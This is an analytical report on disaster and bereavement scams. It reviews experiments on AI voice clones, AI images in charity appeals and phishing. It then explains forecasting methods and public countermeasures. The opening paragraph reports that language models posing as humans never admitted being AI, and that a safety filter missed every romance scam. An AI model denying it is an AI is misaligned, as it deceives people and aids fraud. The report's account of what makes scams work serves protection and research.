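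Asking a suspicious new friend whether he is a bot won't help much. The researchers told models from three companies to pose as a human, then asked them 300 times whether they were bots. None of the answers disclosed that they came from an AI. The researchers also ran safety filters on 250 invented conversations for each type of scam. One filter caught nearly 98% of tax scams but no romance scams, because the early weeks of a romance scam consist of friendly chat. Such a filter might catch a false tax demand sent to a widow but miss a scammer's affectionate messages to her a year later.

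### Cloned voices

Most voice experiments test whether listeners can recognise a clone, and few test whether they would act on a request made in a cloned voice. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service. They played 304 listeners pairs of recordings and asked whether both came from the same person. When a real recording was paired with a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. When the recordings came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes only 11% of the time, so listeners weren't just saying yes to every pair.

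Another 300 listeners heard one recording at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly judged 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. They knew that some voices were fake, which a person answering the phone would not know. But the clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones.

The listeners had never met the speakers. A grandmother who has heard her grandson's voice for years might be better protected, but the evidence on this is thin. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies and found that accuracy was usually between 60% and 80%. In one of the exceptions, the listeners knew the speaker, a university professor, and recognised the clone only 37% of the time. That study also let people answer "no idea", so its figure isn't directly comparable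 with the others, but it doesn't suggest that familiarity is enough.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a real scam call. The researchers had people and AI voices read the same four scripts, about bank fraud, taxes, a lottery and a prize. Twenty-two listeners judged 16 clips and were right only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The researchers describe this as an inability to tell the voices apart, but listeners who couldn't tell them apart should have been right about half the time, and these were systematically wrong. One reason may be that the human clips came from only two speakers, who read scripts with the "ums" already written in. If both sounded stiff, that would have been enough to produce the result.

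These experiments suggest that AI can imitate a particular person well enough to fool many listeners for a few seconds. That matters for a scammer posing as a grandson who has been in a crash, but much less for one posing as the funeral home, because the family may have met the director only once and has no familiar voice to compare. In that case, an AI voice would mainly let scammers attempt more calls by automating them.

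### AI pictures in charity appeals

Donors will often fail to notice that a picture is AI-generated. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, showed 165 people real photographs and AI images. Participants classified 54% of the images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Pavão chose difficult cases, so people may do better with the average picture on social media.

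Most of the evidence suggests that AI pictures don't bring in more money. Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, ran three experiments with 2,580 Americans. Participants read a call for climate action, with or without an AI picture of a flood, wildfire or hurricane, and rated their willingness to make personal sacrifices such as paying higher taxes on petrol. Realistic pictures produced more fear, sadness and guilt, which increased willingness, but also made people feel manipulated, which reduced it. In the first two experiments, these effects roughly cancelled out. In the third, 1,494 participants were asked what they thought they were looking at.

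| What participants saw | Average willingness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Text only | 4.8 |
| AI picture they took for a photograph | 4.9 |
| AI picture labelled as made by AI | 4.6 |
| AI picture they suspected, or weren't sure about | 4.3 |

Participants sorted themselves into the bottom row, so its lower average may not be an effect of suspecting the picture. Someone who distrusts campaigners may be quicker both to suspect the picture and to refuse the sacrifice. It is safer to compare everyone who saw an unlabelled picture with everyone who saw only text, because those groups were assigned at random. About 500 people saw the unlabelled picture and 148 of them took it for a photograph, which puts the whole group's average at about 4.5, below the 4.8 for text alone. Even the people who were fooled were hardly more willing to make the sacrifice than those who saw no picture.

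Supporting a petrol tax is different from donating to flood victims, and these pictures had a slightly theatrical look that newer software can avoid. Studies of charity advertising still show similar effects when people know or suspect that AI was involved. *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* (Arango, Singaraju and Niininen, 2023) reports three experiments in which people who knew a child's face was AI-made felt less empathy and intended to give less. *Can AI-Generated Ads With Future Predictions Drive Higher Donations Than Human-Created Ads?* (Song and Song, 2026) found that the gap between human and AI advertisements narrowed when they included predictions about the future, and that AI advertisements did better when those predictions were concrete. In a donor survey described in *Wise Giving Wednesday*, a column from the charity monitor Give.org, 55% said they would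 be discouraged from giving if an appeal used AI images that no staff member had checked.

Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes three studies by Thomas Talhelm and colleagues in which people could give away some of 100 tokens worth real money. In the first, about a sick girl, a human fundraiser who told the story in the third person collected 74.7 tokens on average, and an AI fundraiser who told it in the first person collected 69.8. The other two combinations collected much less. Only the third study, with 663 participants, used a disaster-relief appeal, and the pattern disappeared when that appeal described an anonymous group instead of a named person. Participants always knew when the fundraiser was an AI, which a scammer would hide, so the finding most relevant to fake appeals is that people respond differently to stories about one named person than to stories about thousands.

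Fakes may harm genuine charities. Researchers at the University of East Anglia examined 171 AI images that charities had used. When a charity hadn't disclosed the AI, commenters argued about whether the pictures were real and ignored the cause. If donors learn to suspect pictures of flooded streets, they will suspect real photographs too, because they can't reliably tell them from fakes.

### From the laboratory to a disaster

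After clicking, a victim loses money only if they enter card details and the bank lets the payment through. One volunteer who clicked, a retired doctor of 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment. If one in ten people who click goes on to pay, the 11% who clicked in that study would mean about 1% paying. Nobody has measured what proportion of people who click on disaster scams go on to pay.

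Participants also knew that researchers would write to them. Heiding and Lermen think this made their volunteers more careful than usual. In the 2024 study it could have had the opposite effect, because participants had described their interests in order to get relevant emails and then received them. That study may also have missed some potential victims, because only 60 of its 101 participants showed any sign of activity after signing up.

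Grief and displacement could increase or reduce what AI adds to deception. Exhausted people may check less, which would help any scammer but make polish less valuable. A family that has waited nine days for a FEMA inspector might believe a badly spelled text, in which case a perfect one gains the scammer nothing. In the nearest laboratory test, Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task, and the task didn't generally make them worse at spotting clones. This is weak evidence about grieving or displaced people, because a memory task lasting a few minutes is much less taxing than a week without sleep.

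Disaster scams also worked before AI because a disaster gives scammers a good story. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews a field test, published in 2017, that sent human-written phishing emails to 7,225 American undergraduates. An email that played on students' worries by threatening their course registration drew clicks from 37.3%, nearly three times the 13.3% rate across all the emails. After a hurricane, everyone in the county shares a few worries that scammers can guess without AI.

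AI therefore probably adds least to the success of a single message in the first days after a disaster, when one story fits everybody. It probably adds more when each victim needs a different story, as after a death, and most when the scammer has to keep talking for months. The donation experiments suggest how small the first effect could be. In the earlier example of a hurricane that displaces 100,000 people, scammers had 3,000 victims. If AI writing raised compliance by 27%, the better of Caffier and colleagues' two results, they would have about 3,800. Raising the share of displaced people who encounter a scam from 61.5% to 77.3%, the bottom and top of GAO's range, would add almost as many.

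### What an ethical study could measure

Nobody should send a false FEMA demand to a family in a shelter to see whether they pay. Existing experiments offer some safeguards to build on. Heiding and Lermen wrote only to volunteers, and anyone who clicked went straight to a page that explained the study. Gressel and colleagues screened people for distress before they began, watched the chats for warning signs, had rules for stopping, and revealed the deception at the end. Their ethics board allowed the study because it judged the risk to be no greater than that of everyday messaging online. It would be hard to make the same claim about a study of recently bereaved people.

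Donors are the easiest group to study. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the 10-cent bonus in the week after a hurricane, using real relief charities and larger sums, and vary whether AI wrote the appeal and whether AI made its picture. The donations would go to those charities, so the study would measure payments without cheating anyone.

To study survivors, researchers could enrol people in coastal counties before the hurricane season and ask them to sort genuine messages from human-made and AI-made fakes, all clearly marked as tests. After a storm, the researchers could give a new set to people in the counties it hit and in those it missed. This would show whether displacement makes people worse at recognising scams, and whether the effect is larger for AI-made scams than for human-made ones. The experiment wouldn't show how many people would pay a scammer.

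For bereaved families, exposure to scams is the sensible thing to measure. Funeral directors could invite families to forward any suspicious messages they receive over the following year, and the study would not add any deception of its own. The forwarded messages would provide the first dated count of scam attempts per death. Researchers could also see how closely each message matched the obituary, although they often couldn't tell whether AI had written it.

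A study of compliance would have to be much larger than those done so far. To distinguish a 15% compliance rate among recently bereaved people from a 10% rate among others, researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group. They would probably find it harder to agree with an ethics board on how soon after a death they can contact the bereaved than to find that many volunteers.

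## Statistical models for predicting a surge

Until better experiments exist, forecasters must rely on existing records. A disaster produces a sudden jump in scams, so the forecaster must estimate how big it will be and how fast it will fade. Deaths happen every day, so the forecaster must instead estimate how many scams follow each one. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of a disaster-scam surge and then checked it against the complaints that came in, but researchers have applied the necessary methods to fraud during the pandemic and to ordinary crime after hurricanes.

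### A jump that fades and a steady rate

The simplest model of a disaster adds a fading jump to the usual level:

complaints in week t = usual level + jump × e^(−kt)

Here t is the number of weeks since the disaster, and k sets how fast the jump fades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the usual level is 50 complaints a week, the jump is 100, and half the jump disappears every three weeks. Complaints start at 150 a week and fall to 100 after three weeks and 75 after six. The disaster produces about 485 extra complaints in all. If half the jump took six weeks to disappear, there would be about 917, so a forecaster who assumed three weeks would get the first week right but miss nearly half of the extra complaints.

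A curve like this might suit fake charities, since registrations of disaster-themed domains peak within days and then drop. Contractor scams can come more than a year after the disaster, so they would need a separate curve tied to repair work.

For single deaths the model is a multiplication:

expected scams = number of deaths × scams per death

Suppose scammers target 1% of bereaved families, an invented figure because nobody has measured the real rate. A county with ten deaths a week would average one scam every ten weeks, so most weeks would have none to predict. A state with 1,000 deaths a week would average ten scams a week, give or take about three by chance. If a new scam method doubled the rate to 2%, analysts would probably notice the increase in the state within a week or two, but might need months to notice it in the county.

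### Estimating the jump from earlier months

An interrupted time series uses the trend before an event to estimate what would have happened without it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explained the method using Italy's 2005 smoking ban, after which hospital admissions for acute heart problems fell by 11%. The formula, as Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected it in 2020, is:

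Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

For scams, Y would be the number of complaints in month T, and T₀ would be the month of the disaster. X is 0 before the disaster and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the monthly trend, β₂ is the jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

Suppose complaints start at 200 a month and rise by two a month, and a hurricane strikes in month 36. Without the hurricane, the expected figure for that month would be 272. If β₂ is 90 and β₃ is −10, the hurricane adds 90 complaints at first, 60 three months later and none after nine months. Before its correction, the formula counted the change in trend from the start of the series instead of from the event. With the same data, that version would give β₂ as 450, and an analyst who took this for the initial jump would get five times the true figure.

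The example also shows that a straight line is the wrong shape for a surge, because after month nine it would predict fewer scams than if there had been no hurricane. Lopez Bernal and colleagues offer other shapes, including a temporary rise, and advise choosing one before looking at the results, because an analyst who tries several will sometimes find an effect in random variation. They also warn about seasonal patterns, other events at the same time, and counts that vary more than a simple chance model allows. Complaint counts probably vary much more than that, since one text campaign can produce dozens of complaints in a day.

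Short records are another difficulty. According to *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, an analyst needs at least two measurements before the event and two after it to estimate the slopes. This is only a minimum, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

*Empty Streets, Busy Internet* (Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2021) used a related method on reports to Britain's Action Fraud. It fitted an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values, to monthly reports from April 2017 to March 2020, then projected them to July 2020 with a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. Total fraud and total cybercrime both rose above that range, though the changes differed between types of fraud and between individuals and organisations. This is good evidence that something unusual happened during the first lockdown. But the paper made this comparison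 afterwards, and the model could not have predicted the rise because it contained no information about the pandemic.

Reports can also be a poor measure of a surge's size. *Making the most of cybercrime and fraud crime report data* gives figures for the year to March 2021, when fraud reports to Action Fraud rose 28%. A telephone survey found a similar rise in fraud itself, 24% since before the pandemic. Reports of computer misuse, such as hacking, rose only 16%, while the survey found an 85% rise.

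Not every jump fades. Buil-Gil, Zeng and Kemp (2021) found in *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high* that offline crime in Northern Ireland returned to its pre-pandemic level after the lockdowns, but online crime stayed high.

### Comparing places the disaster hit and missed

A rise after a hurricane may have nothing to do with the hurricane if scams are rising everywhere. Difference-in-differences corrects for this by subtracting the change in places that the disaster missed:

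effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose monthly complaints go from 40 to 90 in the counties a hurricane hit and from 50 to 65 in similar counties elsewhere. If both groups would otherwise have grown by the same number of complaints, the effect is 50 − 15, or 35 complaints a month. If they would have grown by the same percentage, 30%, the affected counties would have had 52 complaints without the hurricane, and the effect is 38.

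Difference-in-differences works only if the affected and comparison groups would have followed parallel trends without the disaster. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends plotting the gap between the groups period by period to see whether it was stable before the disaster. It also recommends checking whether the data could have revealed a difference in trends, and reporting how much the result would change if the trends were not quite parallel.

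Phua, Wei and Yu (2025), in *Grand Theft Identity*, treated bank branch closures as a natural experiment and found that the closures increased identity theft, particularly in more vulnerable communities. Customers spent more time on mobile apps and bought more online, while unwanted calls and phishing attempts increased. Comparisons of this kind can detect a change in fraud. The result also complicates the study of disasters, since a flood that closes branches might increase identity theft even if no thief knew about the flood.

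Scams on donors are harder to study by comparing counties, because donors live everywhere and no county is unaffected. Displaced families cause a similar problem if they move into the comparison counties and receive scam calls there.

### Fraud and local employment

The most thorough statistical study of what moves fraud complaints concerns jobs. Raval and Rosenbaum, in *The Cyclicality of Fraud*, two economists at the FTC, combined complaints to the FTC, the FBI and several other bodies, with some records going back to 2001. They asked how complaints in a state or metropolitan area changed when local employment did. In simplified form, their model is:

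log(expected complaints) = β × log(employment) + γ × log(population) + place effect + year effect

The place effect accounts for areas where people always complain more, and the year effect removes anything that changed nationwide. β is an elasticity, so if it is −2, a 1% fall in employment goes with a rise of about 2% in complaints.

They found almost no relationship overall. Their four pooled estimates ranged from −0.51 to 0.23, but some types of fraud moved strongly with the economy. The last column below shows what their metropolitan estimates imply for a hypothetical 5% fall in employment with no change in population.

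| Type of complaint | Elasticity | Change if employment falls 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 2.76 | −13% |
| Fraud paid by money transfer (newer data) | 2.31 | −11% |
| Impostors | 0.12 | −1% |
| Identity theft | −1.84 | +10% |
| Telemarketing | −2.77 | +15% |
| Debt collection | −5.55 | +33% |

The impostor figure is indistinguishable from zero. The telemarketing figure is doubtful because complaints to the FTC's separate Do Not Call database did not show the same pattern. Raval and Rosenbaum also report that complaints from people over 60 rise when employment falls. Their state estimate supports this more clearly than their metropolitan estimate, which is −0.34 with a standard error of 0.22 and could easily be due to chance.

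Their explanation for identity theft is the most useful finding for disasters. Thieves use stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits and stimulus payments, and there is more of that money to steal in a recession. Disaster aid gives them the same opportunity. But job losses alone would explain little of the rise after a disaster. A hurricane that eliminated 5% of a county's jobs would add about 10% to identity theft complaints, while the share of Kerr County residents facing identity theft attempts nearly quadrupled.

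The study's annual data can't show weekly changes. A 50% rise lasting six weeks would add less than 6% to a year's complaints. Raval and Rosenbaum also had to assume that the share of victims who complain doesn't change with the economy. They acknowledge that people may complain more in a recession because they have more time or need the money back more. The assumption is harder to defend after a disaster, because power cuts prevent complaints and official warnings encourage them.

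### Ordinary crime after disasters

Studies of other crimes differ on how long the effect of a disaster lasts. Ghosh's *Do Storms Bring Crime?* followed US counties from 1980 to 2020 and found that property crime rose by 8.5% in the decade after a major hurricane, while minor hurricanes had little effect. *Crime Watch* used daily records from Jamaica and found that hurricanes raised crime by 35%, but only while the storm lasted. Both could be right, since the first measured burglary and theft over ten years and the second used daily counts dominated by shootings, but neither shows how long a scam surge lasts.

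Among fraud records, arrest data cover the longest period after a disaster. In *Fraud in disaster*, Aguirre and Lane analysed 275 people charged with crimes after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita and the BP oil spill. Arrests came an average of 49 months after the disaster, and tended to come later for costlier crimes. Many of these crimes were frauds against FEMA or BP rather than scams on individuals, and an arrest can come years after the crime.

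The study can't provide a curve for predicting when the frauds happen. Its model explained 84% of the variation in the time to arrest, but one of its main predictors was the time from the disaster to the trial, which nobody knows before the arrest. The averages also look wrong, since they put the typical trial at 48 months, a month before the typical arrest.

### Reports that arrive quickly enough

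British mobile users can forward suspicious texts to 7726. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) covers 1.2 million reports over four months, an average of about 67,000 a week. It concludes that people report without significant delay, because they report at roughly the hours when scammers are active. A consistent one-day delay would produce the same pattern, but forwarding a text is so easy that the conclusion is probably right. A weekly count of reported texts that mention a flood or an earthquake would be available far sooner than court records.

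Somebody would still have to pick out the relevant reports. *Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning* (2024) tested language models on complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. A complaint counted as a scam only if all three combinations of model and prompt labelled it as one. This rule found 84% of the scams in a labelled test set, and 95% of the complaints it flagged were scams. Similar software could probably label complaints by disaster.

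*Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System* (2009) suggests a simple way to forecast from such a series. It predicted computer attacks with a weighted moving average, which counts recent days more than older ones. The forecasts improved when the data showed only whether any attack had occurred, not how many, because the counts depended heavily on how each victim's detection software was set up. Complaint counts also depend on publicity. The method can follow a surge once it has started, but it can't predict a disaster such as an earthquake.

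### Scaling up the first complaints

The newest count in any complaint series is too low because some victims haven't reported yet. Epidemiologists have the same problem with new infections, and correct for it with nowcasting, which estimates the present from incomplete reports. One version, described in *Nowcast-It*, comes from insurers, who have to estimate claims for accidents that nobody has reported yet.

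*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a table of when cases occurred and how long each took to be reported. This version of the table uses invented numbers for scams reported to a state hotline before a hurricane.

| Week of scam | Reported the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Three weeks later | Total |
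|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Week 2 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 45 |
| Week 3 | 22 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 55 |
| All weeks | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 150 |

Of the 150 complaints, 40% arrived in the same week and 70% by the end of the next. Now suppose the hurricane strikes and the hotline receives 30 complaints about scams in its first week. Compared with the usual 50, that looks like a fall. Dividing by the 40% expected so far gives an estimate of 75:

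30 ÷ 0.40 = 75

Whether 75 is high enough for an alarm depends on how much ordinary weeks vary. Suppose their final totals have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 10. A common rule is to raise the alarm at two standard deviations above the expected level, which gives a threshold of 70 for final totals. The threshold should be higher for a first-week estimate, which is less certain. If three more people than usual happen to report early, the estimate rises by 7.5. Allowing for this, first-week estimates in ordinary weeks would have a standard deviation of about 13, which raises the threshold to 76, so the state doesn't raise the alarm.

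A week later, 56 complaints have arrived, so the estimate is 56 ÷ 0.70 = 80. The estimate is now more reliable, so the threshold drops to 72, and the state raises the alarm. The correction has shortened the state's lead time by a week.

All of this depends on people reporting as quickly as before. If power cuts meant that only 25% of complaints arrived in the first week, the same 30 complaints would imply a total of 120. If television warnings had raised the share to 60%, the total would be 50, which is no surge. The state could reduce this problem by using delays from an earlier hurricane, since Johnson and colleagues' method lets an analyst borrow them from another data set.

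Some records, such as the French police complaints in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), give the date of the report but not of the offence, so the delay between the two can't be calculated.

### Missed surges and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more surges but produces more false alarms. Suppose a state checks 50 counties every week for 20 weeks, for a total of 1,000 checks. Each county normally has 50 complaints a week, but in 20 of the checks a surge has raised the true number to 80. The table shows the average results of using first-week estimates, under the same invented assumptions as before.

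| Alarm if the estimate exceeds | Surges missed, of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.3 | 220 | 7% |
| 70 | 5.5 | 64 | 19% |
| 76 | 8.1 | 24 | 33% |
| 90 | 14.5 | 1 | 82% |

The best row depends on how the forecast is used. Sixty-four false alarms over 20 weeks are tolerable if each one only requires an analyst to read the latest complaints, but not if each one leads banks to delay payments across a county. Waiting for the second week's complaints would cut the missed surges at the two-standard-deviation threshold from about eight to six, with about the same number of false alarms, but by then a fake charity might already have collected most of its donations.

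The state could also set a lower threshold in counties that a storm has just hit, because surges are more common there. Lowering it from 76 to 70 everywhere would add 40 false alarms, most of them in counties with no recent disaster.

### Which predictors to use

Useful predictors are known before the complaints arrive. The ratings below have the same meaning as in the profiles of victims.

| Predictor | What it might predict | Rating | Basis |
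|---|---|---|---|
| Event type | Kind of scam and how long it lasts | Assumed | Officials' accounts of repair times; differences in ordinary crime |
| Amount of damage | Size of the surge | Contested | Studies of ordinary crime |
| Deaths | Fake appeals and bereavement scams | Assumed | No study separates deaths from news coverage |
| Media attention | Fake appeals and new domains | Assumed | Timing of domain registrations and fake obituaries |
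| Aid money | Identity theft | Well supported | Kerr County, employment study, earlier work on FEMA spending |
| Displacement | Number of people approached | Assumed | Census survey without a comparison group |
| Advance notice | When attempts begin | Contested | Jamaican crime, early domain purchases, one company's account |

Aid money is the best-supported predictor of a surge, though the evidence mostly concerns fraud against programmes. Aguirre and Lane cite economists who found more corruption in US states that received more disaster money. In Kerr County, Cook also reported a jump in attempts on payment-processing accounts after the governor and a local foundation announced $40 million for housing on 21 August. His data are weaker than they look, because he counted an application as fraudulent if Socure's software scored it above 0.99 and described the false-positive rate only as "better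 than 1:1". That could mean almost one honest application for every fraudulent one. The software might well flag flood survivors with new phones and temporary addresses, who also apply when aid becomes available.

The evidence on damage comes from studies of ordinary crime. Ghosh found an effect only for major hurricanes, while Arizona State University's *Natural Hazards and Crime* (2024) reported increases after hazards that caused significant but not catastrophic damage, roughly $15 million to $55 million. The same policy brief found that crime rose after severe storms and fell after winter weather. Event type is therefore worth including in a model, but its effect on fraud may differ, because a snowstorm that keeps burglars at home doesn't necessarily stop people from sending phishing emails.

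In Jamaica, a hurricane's effect on crime depended on whether there had been a storm warning. The other evidence on advance notice is weaker, because Cook studied only one flood and many early buyers of storm-related domain names are speculators.

These predictors also tend to rise together. A hurricane that kills 200 people will probably displace more families, get more news coverage and bring more aid than one that kills two. A model with all seven predictors, fitted to ten disasters, would match those ten almost perfectly but could be badly wrong about the next. Aid announcements would be the sensible predictor to start with, because their dates vary within a single disaster, which gives an analyst several chances to test their link to fraud.

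### Where AI would enter the model

AI could affect the size of the jump in complaints more than the rate at which it fades. By making scam messages easier to write and translate, AI could make the jump larger and expose donors in more countries to fraud. In the invented example at the start of this section, doubling the jump would raise the extra complaints from 485 to 970.

Surges have less room to get faster, at least for fake appeals after a famous disaster. Registrations of Venezuelan earthquake domains already peaked the day after the earthquakes, so AI can't make them peak much sooner.

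The largest change from AI may be in the number of events worth exploiting. Suppose a fake appeal costs a scammer $500 in time to set up, and 20 disasters a year would each bring in more than that. If AI cut the cost to $50, and another 180 small floods and house fires would each bring in between $50 and $500, the number of events worth exploiting would rise tenfold, but the new ones would bring in at most $90,000 in total. A forecast of the number of surges would then be far too low even if the forecast of total losses held up. Existing models would handle this change worst, because nobody collects data on events that used to be too small to attract scammers.

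Other parts of the model might not change. Donors have limited attention and money, and they give most in the first days. Ten times as many fake appeals would compete with one another, so they wouldn't raise ten times as much money. The jump for donations might level off, and it would still fade as news coverage declined.

Scammers also still have to collect and move the money. Every new payment account needs a name that a bank or payment company will accept, and AI-made identity documents may help with that. But the number of accounts probably grows more slowly than the number of messages, since many fake donation profiles already share payment and contact details. New payment accounts are therefore likely to predict losses better than new appeals.

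Until there is better evidence, forecasters can reasonably use past disasters to estimate how a surge fades, and run the model with several sizes of jump. A single AI multiplier would give a precise but unsupported answer, because neither the FBI's AI tag nor the experiments measure how many more people scammers now approach.

### When older data stop predicting

A forecaster has to record each forecast and its range before the event to tell whether the model has failed. About one result in 40 should land above a good 95% range. Three of the next ten disasters landing above it would be unlikely to happen by chance, with a probability of about one in 600. Several other observations would suggest which part of the model had changed.

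- **Surges after small events.** Fake appeals regularly follow floods or fires that received only local news coverage and that would once have attracted none.
- **New languages.** Complaints about a disaster come from countries whose languages earlier scammers rarely used, and in numbers that the news coverage there doesn't explain.
- **More appeals per payment account.** The number of appeals rises much faster than the number of accounts that receive the money. This would support the view that AI adds volume but not much income.
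- **A slower decline.** Reports stay high after donations and news coverage have fallen, as online crime did in Northern Ireland after the lockdowns.
- **Rises in unaffected counties.** If scammers use a distant hurricane to approach people everywhere, the difference between affected and unaffected counties could shrink while the total number of scams grows.
- **More scams per death.** Suspicious calls to bereaved families increase across many regions while the number of deaths stays level.

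A change in reporting, such as the one that followed the closure of the national disaster hotline, can look like a surge in fraud. An analyst could check a rise in complaints against data that doesn't depend on victims' reports, such as domain registrations or newly opened payment accounts. If complaints doubled but neither of those rose, better reporting would be the more likely explanation.

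## Warnings, verified lists and screening in use

Officials rarely wait for a statistical alarm before warning the public. Federal and state officials told GAO that prevention is necessary because recovering a victim's money can be difficult or impossible. After almost any large disaster, consumer agencies and charity regulators repeat much the same advice, while platforms and charities add their own lists, payment checks and takedown requests. These organisations mostly publish what they did and when, not how much money they saved. The best evidence on whether warnings work comes from a few experiments and one survey.

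### Warnings after disasters

FEMA corrects false rumours on a web page. One entry corrects the belief that survivors must pay to apply for aid or for an inspection, which scammers exploit to charge fake processing fees. By 6 October 2024, ten days after Helene came ashore, FEMA's *Hurricane Helene* page carried a warning that anyone who claims to represent the agency and asks for donations is probably a scammer. FEMA also sends alerts through a phone app and puts up signs at its recovery centres.

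Officials in one state print cards that list the signs of a scam, and local police and others hand them to survivors. A card works without electricity or a phone signal, and the person handing it out can answer questions. GAO collected these examples from officials but did not test whether any of them reduced losses. Some agencies also print leaflets with QR codes that link to online advice, which is awkward because California's attorney general has told donors to be careful with QR codes.

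Charity regulators usually act within a week. Scotland's regulator, OSCR, published its advice to donors, *Turkey-Syria earthquake* (2023), on 9 February, three days after the earthquakes. The next day, someone opened the Twitter account with the AI-made firefighter picture. Donors who had decided to give only to legitimate charities would have ignored the account's cryptocurrency addresses, but the regulator was advising people in Scotland and the tweets could reach people anywhere.

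English regulators published warnings to donors six days after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Regulators urge donors to support registered charities to help earthquake efforts* (2025), and seven days after the Venezuelan earthquakes, according to the Fundraising Regulator's *Support registered charities to help earthquake aid efforts in Venezuela* (2026). Both warnings came out on the day the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), which raises money jointly for 15 British aid charities, launched its appeal, so donors got a warning and a safe place to give at the same time. But they had neither for about the first week, and registrations of domains related to the Venezuelan earthquakes had peaked on the second day.

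The effect of a week's delay depends on how quickly donations fall off. Suppose that half of all donations arrive in the first four days, half of the remainder in the next four, and so on. Advice on day seven could then influence 30% of the money, and advice on day 26 about 1%. If each halving took eight days, the figures would be 55% and 11%.

Advice can also be issued before an emergency. Lake (2026), in *Government advises public to donate cash in civil emergencies*, reported that the UK government's general emergency advice now asks people to give money rather than goods, and to do so through registered charities. This advice is already available when an emergency begins, though people may have forgotten it by then.

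During the 2019–20 bushfires, Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, opened a phone line for reports of bushfire scams on 7 January 2020, according to Oversixty (2020). The regulator's scam service, Scamwatch, told donors in *Bushfires and scams* to avoid platforms that don't verify fundraisers or don't guarantee a refund if a fundraiser proves fraudulent.

When the government announced the hotline, the ACCC had received 47 reports of bushfire scams since September, SBS News reported. Soon afterwards, VICE reported 86, including 20 calls to the hotline. Nearly as many reports seem to have arrived in a few days as in the previous four months. The hotline made reporting easier, but by then the fires were also in the news around the world, which would have attracted both donors and scammers. The totals don't show how much each cause contributed or how many fake appeals the ACCC stopped.

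Official crime reports would be a poor way to evaluate these warnings. According to the Fundraising Regulator's *Give confidently to registered charities this Giving Tuesday* (2025), British police recorded 561 reports of charity fraud in a year, with losses of £2,160,169. The average reported loss was about £3,850, far more than most people give to a disaster appeal, so people who lose £20 probably seldom report it. A campaign could halve the number of small donations to fake appeals without visibly changing the police figures.

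### Lists of safe recipients

A list of checked charities is easier for a donor to use than a warning, because the donor chooses from organisations that someone else has already examined instead of deciding whether a stranger's appeal is fraudulent. A list also avoids the false alarms that automatic screening produces when fraud is rare, but honest groups that aren't on it lose donations.

Donar Seguro, the directory of 37 organisations working on the Venezuelan earthquakes, sends donors to each organisation's own payment channels and collects no money itself. As Brand described it, donors can filter the list by where they live, with 31 options in the United States, 28 in Europe and 35 elsewhere. Each entry describes the organisation's work and tax status. The list includes UN agencies and large charities such as Save the Children, along with Venezuelan networks such as Alimenta la Solidaridad,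 which runs community kitchens.

Brand's article appeared on 20 July, 26 days after the earthquakes, though the directory may have opened earlier. By then most emergency giving was probably over. A verified list is still useful for the slower giving that pays for rebuilding, but there seem to be no figures on how many donors have used the directory.

The DEC does a similar job with far more publicity. Civil Society's *Disasters Emergency Committee launches Venezuela earthquake appeal* (2026) reported that the main British broadcasters showed films supporting the appeal and that the government would match the first £2 million in donations. The broadcasts and matched donations probably draw some donors away from fake appeals, although nobody has measured the effect.

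US officials recommend several services for checking charities. Charity Navigator, CharityWatch and the tax authority's search tool hold information about real charities, while the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker holds reports of suspected scams. A new fake fund will be missing from both the tax authority's list and Scam Tracker. Absence from the tax authority's list is a reason for caution, but absence from Scam Tracker may only mean that nobody has complained yet.

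A missing name on a register also doesn't prove that a village relief group is fake, because most charities in England and Wales with an income under £5,000 a year don't have to register. Registration doesn't guarantee that a charity is honest, either. The Charity Commission handled 374 concerns in 2025–26 about people abusing charitable status for private benefit, up from 211 two years earlier, according to Civil Society's *Charities face rise in attacks from bad actors, Charity Commission warns* (2026). But that is only about two concerns per 1,000 of the roughly 170,000 charities on its register, and not every concern will prove justified. A registered charity is still a much safer choice than an unknown one.

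Impersonation is the larger weakness, because a scammer can use the name of a charity that passes every check. Civil Society's *Islamic Relief Worldwide warns about threat of website cloning after being targeted* (2026) described a site called Aid Gaza, which copied the charity's material, called itself an "Islamic Relief initiative" and directed visitors to cryptocurrency wallets. The charity published warnings and a list of its official donation channels, opened a portal for reports and asked for the copies to be removed. Its adviser Mohammad Shakir acknowledged that removal can take time and offenders can quickly move to another domain. The list of official channels is probably the most durable of these measures, since it remains correct however many copies appear.

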